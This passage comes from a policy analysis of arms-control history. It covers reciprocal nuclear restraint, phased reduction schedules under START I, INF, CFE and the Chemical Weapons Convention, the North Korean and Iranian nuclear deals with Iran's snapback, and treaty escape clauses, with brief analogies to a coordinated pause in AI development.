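American officials also remembered that Khrushchev had started a test moratorium in 1958 and abruptly resumed testing three years later. Many in President Ronald Reagan's administration were determined not to be fooled again. The timing made them suspicious too, because the United States was in the middle of a nuclear modernisation programme while the Soviet one had slowed. Some officials believed the Soviet Union had rushed through an unusual number of tests just before the halt. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests", so a mutual halt would prevent the Americans from catching up.

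A pause in AI could easily meet the same objection. If a country announces one just after training a powerful new model, its rival may see the pause as an attempt to lock in a lead. Bidgood and Revill suggest that states should make such offers when both sides are at similar stages of modernisation.

The way Gorbachev made the offer may also have hurt it. He wrote privately to Reagan only a day before announcing the halt on television, and American officials took the offer as a publicity stunt. The White House then rushed out its Nevada invitation ahead of the Soviet broadcast, and Moscow dismissed the invitation as a distraction. A state following Osgood's rule about public announcements may therefore need to talk privately with its rival first.

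The halt brought some benefits, but too late to prevent the Soviet Union's losses from going first. Bidgood and Revill credit it with reviving discussion of test limits, which led to a joint verification experiment in 1988 and the ratification of two older testing treaties in 1990. They also cite the political scientists Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman, who concluded that the halt improved the Soviet Union's image among the American public, US allies and a few members of Reagan's administration. These effects are hard to separate from those of Gorbachev's other reforms and the general thaw in relations.

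Gorbachev declared another, similar one-year halt to nuclear testing in October 1991, but by then the Cold War had ended. This time it prompted a bill in Congress for a temporary American halt. The bill became law a year later, and the United States has kept to a moratorium since.

### The parallel withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced cuts to American nuclear forces. He pledged to eliminate all ground-launched theatre weapons, which are meant for regional wars, and to remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. He also took strategic bombers off alert and cancelled several new missiles. He said he would do this whatever the Soviet Union did, but he invited it to take parallel steps.

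Gorbachev answered eight days later. He promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells and mines, remove tactical weapons from ships, and take bombers and 503 long-range missiles off alert. He also offered to cut the Soviet strategic arsenal below the limit in START, the treaty the two countries had signed that July. Bush announced more cuts in January 1992, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, did the same the next day.

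Of the three initiatives, this one looks most like the sequence Osgood described, although Bush's first step was large. Bush also prepared the other side more carefully than Gorbachev had in 1985. An American diplomat briefed Gorbachev in Moscow, and Bush telephoned him before going on television.

The cuts were large, but Bush's government had less and less use for the weapons he was giving up. The US Navy already wanted to remove nuclear-armed Tomahawk missiles from its surface ships, pressure was growing within NATO to withdraw short-range weapons, and Bush wanted to save money. His defence secretary, Dick Cheney, worried that some of the cuts would weaken the protection of allies. Still, most of the steps suited the United States anyway, so it stood to lose little if Moscow did not reciprocate.

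The Soviet Union had its own reasons to respond. A failed coup in August had raised fears about who controlled its nuclear weapons, and these fears had led Bush to act. Its economy was also in crisis, and a Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles, a significant part of the military budget. Even so, many senior officials in Moscow doubted that Bush's offer was genuine, and Gorbachev's side had to persuade them. Bush's speech probably affected the speed and form of the Soviet cuts, but it is much less clear that a similar speech would have produced them a decade earlier.

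The two governments acted faster by avoiding a long negotiation, but they agreed on no inspections to prove that the cuts had taken place. Satellites can detect missile launchers and submarines, but they cannot count small warheads in a storage building. American officials later complained that Russia had not carried out all its promises, and without inspections neither side could settle the question. According to Bidgood and Revill, no legally binding treaty limits either country's theatre nuclear weapons even now.

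### Looking for a pattern across decades

Three famous episodes cannot show how rivals usually behave, and historians may remember the successes better than the unanswered gestures. Goldstein and Freeman's 1990 book *Three-Way Street* looked for a broader pattern in relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China during the Cold War. It used event data, in which researchers score thousands of reported actions, such as visits, threats and treaties, for cooperation or hostility.

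Goldstein and Freeman then tested whether one country's recent conduct helped to predict another's, after allowing for the second country's own past conduct. They needed to allow for this because a country that was friendly last month will probably be friendly this month, even if its rival has done nothing. They still found signs of reciprocity in the superpowers' behaviour, which is better evidence for Osgood's general idea than any single case.

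The finding is less useful for judging a particular concession. If one country grows friendlier after another does, both may be responding to a shared cause, such as a recent crisis. Scores that combine speeches, trade and arms control also cannot show whether a rival answers military restraint that requires sacrifice as readily as it answers a friendly visit.

A more serious weakness of event data, for a state worried about cheating, is that they contain only what became public. In 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking for anything in return. His advisers considered their military value small, and the United States still had its nuclear deterrent. The Soviet Union seemed to reciprocate, and in 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Anyone scoring the news that year would have recorded cooperation on both sides. The Soviet Union then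 secretly built up a vast biological weapons programme, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin did not publicly admit until 1992 that the programme had continued.

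## How did arms treaties phase their reductions?

The Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, gave its members nine months to destroy their stocks. Between 1987 and 1993, governments signed four treaties that allowed more time for reductions and required more verification. Members declared what they had, inspectors checked those declarations against what they found, and members then destroyed weapons by fixed dates.

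### START I's three ceilings

START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, took effect in December 1994, more than three years after it was signed. By then the Soviet Union had dissolved, and Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had inherited its obligations under the treaty. The treaty text, in the State Department's *START Treaty*, allows seven years for the cuts and sets equal ceilings for both sides at the end of each of three phases. The starting figures below come from the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Russian/Soviet Strategic Nuclear Forces*.

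| | Missile launchers and bombers | All warheads | Warheads on missiles | Most warheads a complying side could trail by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared, September 1990 | US 2,246; USSR 2,500 | US 10,563; USSR 10,271 | US 8,210; USSR 9,416 | |
| Phase 1, month 36 | 2,100 | 9,150 | 8,050 | 1,413 |
| Phase 2, month 60 | 1,900 | 7,950 | 6,750 | 1,200 |
| Phase 3, month 84 | 1,600 | 6,000 | 4,900 | 1,950 |

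The last column assumes that one side cuts exactly to the new ceiling while the other neither cuts further nor builds more. In the first phase, the worst case is a Soviet cut to 9,150 while the United States keeps all 10,563. With a single deadline instead of phases, the Soviet Union could have cut to 6,000 while the United States still had 10,563, or 76 percent more. The phases limited the rival's advantage to at most about a third, provided the complying side noticed the breach before making its next cut.

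The talks could also have collapsed without anyone cheating. If both sides had finished a phase and then stopped, both would have been under the same ceiling.

Equal ceilings also took more from whichever side was ahead. The Soviet Union had about 1,200 more missile warheads than the United States, which had more warheads on bombers. Missile warheads can reach their targets within half an hour. To meet the first ceilings, the Soviet Union had to remove at least 1,366 of them and the United States only 160. If the process had failed after three years, the Soviet lead in missile warheads would already have been gone.

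Both sides initially cut faster than required. By January 1998, just after the first deadline, the United States had 7,986 warheads, while Russia and Ukraine together had 7,612, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Forces* (1998). The United States then slowed down. Two years later, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* listed 7,763 American warheads and 6,998 for Russia and Ukraine. In July 2001, just over four months before the final deadline, the United States still had 7,013, about a thousand above the final limit, while Russia and Ukraine together were 12 below it.

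For a while, Russia had gone well below what START required and was waiting for the United States to follow. On the final deadline, Russia reported 5,518 warheads and said it expected the United States to reach the limit too, in a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute. According to the State Department's *START Treaty Final Reductions* (2001), the United States had reached it.

A ceiling doesn't prevent a state from cutting more than the treaty requires and falling behind its rival. *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* lists 5,576 warheads for the United States and 3,909 for Russia as of January 2009, both within the same limit. Russia was short of money and its Soviet missiles were ageing, so it would probably have retired many of them even without the treaty.

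These totals are a rough guide to what each side could fire. Under the counting rules, an American bomber equipped for nuclear cruise missiles usually counted as ten warheads but could carry up to twenty. A warhead also stayed in the count until its owner destroyed the launcher, so Ukraine was still counted as having warheads after it had sent them all to Russia.

### Larger cuts by the side with more

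The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate all the missiles it covered. The Soviet Union had more of these missiles, and the Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* reports that 1,846 Soviet missile systems and 846 American ones were eliminated.

The INF Treaty (Reagan Library, 1987) gave the two sides 18 months to eliminate missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres and three years to eliminate those with ranges of 1,000 to 5,500. The longer-range group had one interim ceiling. By month 29, each side could keep only enough missiles to carry 200 warheads, with at most 180 of those on deployed missiles. The two sides were therefore roughly level at the start of the last seven months.

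Another rule governed the order of destruction. At month 29, ballistic missiles could not make up a larger share of what a side had left than they had in November 1987. The United States had both ballistic missiles, which arrive within minutes, and much slower cruise missiles. Without the rule, it could have scrapped the cruise missiles first and kept the ones Moscow feared most until the end. The Soviet Union's existing missiles in this class were all ballistic, so the rule did not affect it.

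Before month 29, the treaty set no numerical ceiling on the longer-range missiles and only required each side to begin reductions and continue them. A side that destroyed its missiles quickly could have ended up ahead of a slower rival in its reductions. But each side had to announce eliminations at least 30 days in advance and update its figures every six months, so either could see the other's pace and slow down to match it.

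The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990 by the members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, set its reduction stages as percentages instead. Its purpose was to make surprise attacks and large offensives harder, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2022). The treaty text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* allowed each alliance 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles and 20,000 artillery pieces, plus set numbers of combat aircraft and attack helicopters.

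Each state calculated its "reduction liability", roughly the difference between what it had and what it could keep. It then had to complete at least 25 percent of that reduction by month 16, 60 percent by month 28 and all of it by month 40. These deadlines applied to each category of weapon separately, so a state could not delay scrapping its tanks by scrapping extra guns.

In an invented example, one alliance has 40,000 tanks, the other has 24,000, and both must cut to 20,000. At the first deadline they have 35,000 and 23,000, and at the second 28,000 and 21,600. The gap shrinks from 16,000 tanks to 12,000, then to 6,400, and finally to zero. If the process stops early, the stronger side is still ahead, but by less than when it began. The weaker side risks only 1,000 tanks in the first phase. START I's equal ceilings close such a gap sooner, but they require the larger side to make most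 of its extra cuts at the start, and it may well refuse.

START I had a specific reduction schedule for the Soviet SS-18, a heavy missile that counted as ten warheads. The Soviet Union had 308 SS-18 launchers, and the United States had nothing comparable. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *START* (1991), the Soviet Union promised in a separate letter to eliminate 22 launchers a year for seven years, which would halve the force to 154.

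### Counting the stock and watching it go

A ceiling or a percentage cut is of little use unless each side knows what the other started with. Under the INF Treaty, each side listed its missiles, launchers and bases as of 1 November 1987 and updated the list within 30 days of the treaty taking effect. Between 30 and 90 days after that date, inspectors could visit the listed bases and support sites, except for the missile factories.

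The conventional forces treaty allowed 120 days for counting each state's equipment. During that time, a state could scrap equipment at no more than two sites at once, compared with 20 afterwards. Without such a limit, a state could destroy part of its stock before anyone had counted the whole.

Under START I, reductions began before inspectors had checked the baseline data. The two governments exchanged data for September 1990, and the United States began destroying missile silos in Missouri in December 1993, but the Federation of American Scientists dates the first baseline inspections to March 1995. The delay did little harm, because the inspections lasted 120 days and the first ceiling took effect more than two years after they ended.

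New production can also undo a baseline. The INF Treaty banned production and flight tests of the missiles from its first day, so neither side could replace what it was destroying. START I allowed production but counted each new weapon early. A new silo counted as holding a missile once the digging and concrete work were finished, or twelve months after digging began, whichever came first. A submarine's missile launchers counted from the day the submarine first entered the water. Unlike someone copying software, a state that tried to rebuild would normally exceed the limit, in view of satellites, long before it had a weapon ready to use.

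A state can put warheads back on a missile much faster than it can build a silo. START I let each side meet part of its cuts by declaring fewer warheads on existing missiles, up to a total of 1,250. For the deeper of these reductions, a side had to destroy the platform that held the warheads and fit a new one.

Destruction had to be thorough enough for visiting inspectors to confirm. Under the INF rules, the Americans had to cut their cruise missiles in two lengthwise and cut the launchers at places that were not assembly joints, so that nobody could simply bolt the launchers back together. Soviet inspectors checked the items beforehand, and both sides signed a record afterwards. But before a missile arrived for destruction, its owner could remove and keep the nuclear device and guidance system.

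None of these treaties made a state's second phase of reductions depend on these checks proving that the other side had completed its first. If one side failed to meet a ceiling, the other had to raise the breach in a joint commission and decide for itself whether to keep cutting.

### The largest cut came last

With the payoffs used earlier, a schedule of shrinking steps is safe if each step is at most a third of the remaining cuts. None of the three treaties with phased percentages or ceilings came close to meeting that limit in its final phase. The conventional forces treaty left 40 percent of its cuts to the final phase, and START I left 43 percent of the American warhead cuts and 46 percent of the Soviet ones.

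The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, left even more of the destruction until the end. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the inspections, and its *A. Declarations* gives the order of destruction, which divides chemical weapons into three categories. For the most dangerous category, a state that joined at the start had to destroy 1 percent by 2000, 20 percent by 2002, 45 percent by 2004 and everything by 2007, leaving 55 percent for the last three years.

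The schedule started small for practical reasons. Destroying nerve gas safely takes specialised plants, and the convention lists building confidence early and gaining experience gradually among its aims. A first instalment of 1 percent tests the plant and the inspectors at almost no risk. But it also leaves most of the stock, and so most of the temptation to cheat, until the end. States mostly completed these treaties' reductions, on time or late, but probably more because of the end of the Cold War and the age and cost of the weapons than because of the schedules.

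The convention allowed for delays. A state that could not meet an interim deadline had to request an extension at least 180 days beforehand and submit a plan for meeting the next deadline. An extension did not reduce the later targets, so the state had to catch up. The other members could also extend the final deadline, on conditions that included reports every 90 days. They could not extend it beyond April 2012, 15 years after the convention took effect.

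The two largest possessors, Russia and the United States, missed even that deadline. Russia did not destroy its first 1 percent until 2003, three years late, by which time the United States had destroyed more than 20 percent. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017 and the United States in 2023. The other members demanded plans and progress reports but let the work continue.

For several years the United States was destroying its chemical weapons while Russia had hardly begun, which is the imbalance the instalments were meant to prevent. The United States lost little, because its security did not depend on these weapons and Congress had ordered most of them destroyed in 1985, before there was a treaty. Russia's delay was not much evidence of bad faith, because it lacked the money and the destruction plants. But a state that was stalling on purpose could have given the same excuse,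 and its partners would have had difficulty telling the difference.

### Weapons outside the count and after the cuts

All these schedules measure reductions against the weapons a state declares. A state that hid a fifth of its chemical weapons could destroy the rest on time and meet every percentage target. In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stock, someone used a Soviet-developed type of nerve agent, Novichok, in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. The amount used was too small to prove that a hidden arsenal existed, but checking Russia's progress against the destruction schedule could not have revealed one.

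The other treaties had similar gaps. START I allowed inspections of suspect sites, but only to look for secret assembly of mobile missiles. The conventional forces treaty covered Europe only as far east as the Ural Mountains, and the Soviet Union moved large amounts of equipment beyond them before signing. This was lawful and Western governments knew about it, but it meant the percentage reductions didn't apply to that equipment.

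Once a schedule of cuts is complete, a complying state has no further cuts to withhold if its rival cheats. The INF Treaty eliminated the declared missiles by 1991, and its inspection rights expired in 2001, after 13 years. The United States later concluded that Russia had tested and produced a new cruise missile of a banned range (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 2017). Russia denied this. With no cuts left to withhold, the United States would have had to develop new missiles of its own.

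The conventional forces treaty initially met its own goals. By September 1994 its members had destroyed more than 18,000 pieces of equipment, a third of them Russian, according to *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty*, and the last phase ended in 1995. But the Warsaw Pact had dissolved before the treaty took effect, and most of its former members later joined NATO, so a balance between two alliances mattered less and less to Moscow. Russia stopped taking part in 2007 and formally left in 2023. NATO governments could suspend their own obligations in reply, but neither they nor Russia could recover the tanks they had scrapped in the 1990s.

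## What happened when each step waited for the other side's verified step?

The treaties of 1987 to 1993 gave both sides the same deadlines, and neither had to prove it had finished one phase before the other began the next. Negotiators over the North Korean and Iranian nuclear programmes did make some steps depend on proof. The exchange was also less symmetrical than in an arms treaty. One side limited its nuclear work and the other provided fuel, reactors, money or sanctions relief, so each risked a different kind of loss.

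### North Korea's freeze

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In the early 1990s North Korea was making plutonium in a small reactor at Yongbyon, which could produce about six kilograms a year, roughly enough for one bomb. It was also building two much larger reactors. In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, found signs that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted. In 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs, and the Clinton administration considered bombing the site.

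Instead, the two governments signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. The text in the IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994) sets this order:

| When | North Korea | United States and partners |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 month | Freeze the reactors and related plants, with IAEA monitoring | |
| Within 3 months | Start reducing trade barriers | The same, and start sending heavy fuel oil |
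| Within 6 months, if possible | | Sign a contract to supply modern light-water reactors |
| Once that contract exists | Readmit routine inspectors to sites outside the freeze | |
| When much of the reactor project is complete | Account for all nuclear material, past and present | Then deliver the key nuclear components |
| When the project is complete (target 2003) | Finish dismantling the old reactors | |

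North Korea could keep its old reactors, and keep its early plutonium production secret, until its partners had built much of what they had promised. The United States could withhold the nuclear components until North Korea had opened its records. But nearly everything after the first year depended on construction work, so delays in building would also delay the inspections and the dismantling.

The American-led consortium fell far behind schedule in building the reactors. It signed the supply contract eight months late and did not pour the first concrete until August 2002. Clinton (1994) had promised the North Korean leader, in *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances*, that he would use the full powers of his office to arrange the reactors and the interim energy. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994*, the administration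 depended on Congress to carry out the deal. Republicans, many of them hostile to the deal, won control of both houses within weeks of its signing. The interim oil shipments often arrived late, and Washington lifted most of its trade restrictions only in 2000.

North Korea kept the plutonium freeze, and American technicians helped seal the spent fuel rods in canisters. But in the late 1990s, North Korea secretly began acquiring uranium enrichment equipment with help from the network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan. The framework prohibited enrichment only indirectly, by committing North Korea to a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned it. The inspectors monitoring the freeze at Yongbyon had no mandate to search the rest of the country for centrifuges.

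American officials confronted North Korea about enrichment in October 2002. They said North Korean officials had admitted it, which North Korea later denied. The consortium stopped the oil shipments, and by the end of December North Korea had expelled the inspectors. It restarted the small reactor in February 2003, reprocessed the spent rods that year and tested its first bomb in 2006.

### What the freeze was worth

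In November 2002 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated that the enrichment plant could produce enough uranium for two or more bombs a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. It estimated that the two large unfinished reactors would have produced about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year. That is enough for more than 30 bombs a year, using the IAEA's rule of thumb of eight kilograms a bomb. North Korea's economy collapsed in the 1990s, so it might never have finished those reactors, but they decayed during the freeze and it later abandoned them. The freeze also stopped the small reactor for eight years, in which it would have produced nearly 50 kilograms of plutonium.

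The freeze therefore held back much more bomb material than the secret work could have produced in the same years. The United States spent about 400 million dollars on the arrangement, mostly on oil, and South Korea and Japan paid most of another 1.5 billion for reactors that were never completed. But North Korea gained time to learn uranium enrichment, a second way to make bomb material that is much easier to hide. In 2010 it showed the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker a modern enrichment hall that it said held 2,000 centrifuges.

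Washington cut off the oil over a plant that was probably years from producing anything. This gave North Korea a reason to end the freeze, and within months it had material for about five bombs from the rods. Hecker argued in his 2023 book *Hinge Points* that the United States should have kept the freeze while it dealt with enrichment separately. Officials who wanted to end the deal objected to rewarding a government that had cheated, but the CIA's figures support Hecker. The framework gave little guidance on a middle course because it set out no partial penalties and named nobody to rule on a suspected breach.

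### Iran's money in instalments

Iran's dispute with the West was mainly about uranium. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, and bombs use about 90 percent. By 2013 Iran was enriching some uranium to 20 percent, which takes about nine tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

E3+3 and Iran's *Joint Plan of Action* (2013) set out a six-month deal, renewable by mutual consent, between Iran and Britain, France, Germany, China, Russia and the United States. Iran would enrich no uranium above 5 percent. It would dilute half its stock of 20 percent enriched uranium and keep the other half as an oxide for reactor fuel, which takes extra work to enrich further. It would also make no further advances at its main nuclear sites and let inspectors visit its two enrichment plants daily. The six powers would suspend sanctions on several Iranian industries and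 impose no new nuclear-related sanctions.

The powers would also give Iran access to 4.2 billion dollars of its own restricted money in instalments. According to RFE/RL, the first 550 million was due on 1 February 2014, if the IAEA confirmed that Iran was keeping its commitments. Seven more payments had followed by July, two of them tied to progress in diluting the stock of uranium enriched to 20 percent. If Iran had broken the deal after the first payment, it would have left with about an eighth of the money. If the powers had stopped paying, Iran could have resumed enriching to 20 percent fairly soon, but it would have had to replace the uranium it had already diluted.

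Both sides broadly kept this bargain and extended it until they had negotiated a permanent one. This is the best evidence from either case for small, verified steps. However, the main oil and banking sanctions stayed in force throughout, so Iran still had a much larger reward to gain.

### The 2015 agreement

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 2015, usually called the Iran nuclear deal, returned to large steps. After Adoption Day, 18 October 2015, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and removed about two thirds of its centrifuges. It also took out the core of its unfinished reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium, and filled the core with concrete.

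Iran received the main relief only after the IAEA had confirmed all this. Under United Nations Security Council Resolution 2231, the Council's earlier sanctions resolutions would end as soon as the Council received the IAEA's report. That happened on Implementation Day, 16 January 2016 (United Nations, 2018). The European Union and the United States lifted or suspended their main nuclear-related sanctions on the same day.

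The next date was Transition Day, in October 2023 at the latest. By then the American administration was supposed to ask Congress to repeal sanctions that presidents had only waived, and Iran was supposed to seek ratification of an agreement giving inspectors wider access. Resolution 2231 would end on Termination Day, 18 October 2025. Some nuclear limits would last longer, including a 15-year cap on enrichment at 3.67 percent.

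The Obama administration estimated Iran's breakout time, the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, at two to three months before the deal and at least a year under it. Building the bomb would take longer. With inspectors in the known plants every day, a year would give other governments ample time to discover a breakout attempt there and respond. The estimate was much less informative about a secret plant, which was how North Korea had cheated.

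### How snapback worked

If Iran cheated, the Western powers would need to restore the United Nations sanctions, but Russia or China could veto any new resolution to impose them. The negotiators got round this by making the Council vote on whether to continue the relief. Resolution 2231 sets out the procedure:

1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another.
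2. A Council member proposes a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes within 30 days of the notification.
4. If the resolution fails, the six old sanctions resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

A Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. Under snapback, Britain, France or the United States could therefore end the sanctions relief by vetoing a resolution to continue it. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to preserve the relief, because vetoing that resolution would also end it. The notifying state could stop the countdown to renewed sanctions by reporting that the parties had resolved the problem. The returning sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts signed in good faith, so Iran could keep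 some of what it had gained.

The procedure cut the formal response time to 30 days, but its all-or-nothing penalty was hard to use against small breaches. The resolution also recorded Iran's warning that it would treat any return of the sanctions as grounds to stop complying.

### Iran as the complying party

President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its main nuclear limits. The United States reimposed sanctions in two batches, after 90 and 180 days. Foreign companies that dealt with Iran also risked penalties, so most large European firms left. Iran's oil exports fell from around 2.5 million barrels a day to under half a million in 2019.

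Iran had few ways to respond. It could complain to the commission of participants, but the commission could not make Washington return or make a European bank lend. As a participant, Iran could also have triggered snapback over the American breach, but this would only have restored sanctions against Iran. Its only real remedy was to reduce its own compliance. It had already sent away its uranium and disabled the Arak reactor, and it could not recover the trade it had been promised.

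Iran stayed within the main limits for a year, hoping Europe would make up for the lost business. From May 2019, it abandoned the limits in stages about 60 days apart. It let its uranium stock grow past the cap, enriched slightly above 3.67 percent, and dropped the restrictions on centrifuge research. It then resumed enrichment at Fordow, an underground site, and in January 2020 announced it would no longer observe any limit on centrifuge numbers. It said it could reverse each step if the others met their commitments.

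Iran's response was proportionate, much like the ones Schelling recommended, and in its early stages it left room for a settlement, but it did not recover the money Iran had lost. The trade channel that Britain, France and Germany set up to avoid American sanctions completed a single transaction before its owners closed it in 2023. Iran's later steps were harder to reverse. In 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 percent and restricted inspections. By February 2023 a senior Pentagon official estimated that Iran could produce enough fissile material for one bomb in about 12 days.

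Those steps strengthened Iran's bargaining position and increased the other side's fear, but they did not bring the sanctions relief Iran wanted. They also made it easier for Western governments to treat Iran as the party in breach, which mattered when they turned to snapback.

### The European snapback of 2025

The United States had tried to trigger snapback in August 2020. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected, mostly because a country that had left the deal was no longer a participant, and the Council took no action.

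Britain, France and Germany (the E3) had never left the deal. On 28 August 2025 they notified the Council, each "acting individually" as a participant (E3, 2025). By then Iran had been openly exceeding the deal's limits for six years. Snapback would expire with Resolution 2231 in October, so the three countries had to act soon or lose it. Israel and the United States had also bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June, and Iran had shut inspectors out of them.

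The E3 offered to extend the resolution if Iran restored cooperation with inspectors, accounted for its uranium and returned to serious negotiations. On 9 September Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA on resuming cooperation, but the E3 wanted more concrete action. Ten days later a draft Security Council resolution to continue the sanctions relief failed without a veto, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). A Russian and Chinese proposal for six more months failed by the same margin on 26 September (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, 2025), and the sanctions returned the next evening.

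Russia and China refused to recognise the result, arguing that the procedure was invalid and that all the sanctions ended permanently on 18 October. The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) objected that the Europeans had bypassed the deal's process for settling disputes. The E3 (2025) replied that they had followed Resolution 2231 exactly.

Restoring the sanctions on paper proved much easier than enforcing them. The negotiators had protected the return of the sanctions from a veto, but not the monitoring needed to enforce them. A year after the sanctions returned, the committee that oversees them still had not met, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026). On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed another year's mandate for the expert panel that was supposed to monitor violations. The National's *Russia and China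 veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reported that Britain insisted the sanctions themselves remained in force.

Snapback has also failed to get inspectors back into the bombed sites. Iran dropped its new agreement with the IAEA within months. Israel and the United States started a second war when they attacked Iran in February 2026, and in September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The agency estimates that before the 2025 strikes Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. That is enough for ten bombs if enriched further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

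In mid-November 2026 the IAEA still could not verify the location or condition of that uranium. It had also never inspected an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reported that Iran argued it did not have to accept full monitoring while the United States was threatening to attack it. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (2026) reported that the United States and the E3 pressed Iran again at a board meeting on 19 November and accused it of "stonewalling".

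Snapback is not to blame for all of this. The inspectors lost access after the June strikes, two months before the E3 acted, and the war has since given Iran a stronger reason to hide what remains. Even so, restoring the sanctions did not produce the cooperation that the E3 had sought by threatening them.

### The order of irreversible steps

North Korea's deal left the irreversible steps until the end, and it collapsed before either side had to take them. That protected each side from a one-sided loss, but it left North Korea with a reactor it could restart within two months. In Iran's deal, Iran took its hardest steps first. It needed years to rebuild what it had given up, while an American president could restore sanctions with a signature.

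The 2013 interim deal matched the two sides' steps better than the 2015 deal did, because each side could stop or reverse most of its concessions fairly quickly. The 2015 negotiators could have come closer to this by storing Iran's uranium in a third country, with a right to take it back if sanctions returned. But anything that reduces Iran's losses from withdrawing also shortens its breakout time, and so increases what the United States stands to lose. When the parties reach irreversible steps, they could exchange them in small portions, such as a tonne of uranium for the permanent repeal of one sanction. Uranium is easy to divide, but a government may not be able to promise that its legislature will keep passing the repeals.

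Someone also has to decide whether each portion has arrived. The IAEA could count Iran's centrifuges, but no comparable body judged whether Iran was getting the trade it had been promised. Snapback let each participant judge a breach for itself, which prevented Russia and China from blocking the procedure but gave them no reason to accept the judgment. In the September 2025 debate, France dated the breakdown to Iran's breaches from 2019, and China dated it to the American withdrawal in 2018. A neutral panel with a short deadline could have ruled on both sides' conduct before either began retaliating, though it might not have settled that argument.

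No ruling or return of equipment can remove what a state has learned. American officials concluded during talks on reviving the 2015 Iran nuclear deal that its limits would no longer give them a full year's warning, because Iran now knew how to build and run much faster centrifuges (*The Wall Street Journal*, February 2022). Any new deal would need tighter limits to give the same warning. AI developers can't unlearn a method either.

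## What do withdrawal, escape and expiry clauses protect against?

The Iran nuclear deal had no withdrawal clause, so the United States could leave it in 2018 without giving notice. Formal treaties usually have clauses for leaving, exceeding a limit, or ending the arrangement on a set date. Drafters often wrote these clauses with visible dangers in mind, such as a country outside the treaty starting to arm, and the clauses have worked better against those dangers than against secret cheating.

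### Building more because others do

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of Britain, the United States and Japan. France and Italy did not accept those limits, and Britain feared it might have to stay within its own while France and Italy kept building. Article 21, known as the "escalator clause", therefore let a party exceed its limits if it believed that an outsider's new ships endangered its security. The party had to tell the others how much it wanted to add and why. It did not need their consent, but they could add a proportionate amount in the same class of ship. Britain used the clause in 1936 to keep about 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it was due to scrap.

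By then Japan had walked out of the talks on a successor treaty. Britain, the United States and France signed one without it in March 1936, limiting new battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. The gun limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan did not accept it by April 1937, and Japan refused. The United States had waited for the answer and gave its next battleships 16-inch guns. Britain wanted its ships sooner and had already ordered 14-inch guns, which it kept to avoid a delay. A right to match a rival protects a state less if it has to commit to its own plans before it knows what the rival will do.

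The 1936 treaty also had an escape clause that its parties could use if an outside state built bigger ships. In February 1938 the three parties asked Japan to confirm that it was staying within the treaty's size limits, and Japan declined. Britain and the United States announced at the end of March that they would use the clause, and in June all three parties agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons.

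The three parties were guessing when they set the new ceiling, and they set it too low. The battleship *Yamato*, which Japan began building in secret in November 1937, displaced more than 60,000 tons and had 18-inch guns. It entered service in December 1941, over a year before the first American battleship built to the new ceiling. Still, the clause let the three parties respond without abandoning their treaty, and they kept sharing their building plans with one another.

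Japan had no obligations under the 1936 treaty, so it was not cheating. An escape clause helps a complying state less when another party to the agreement cheats in secret. The cheating state has no reason to invoke the clause, since doing so would reveal its violation, and the complying state cannot respond to ships it does not know about.

### Leaving for "supreme interests"

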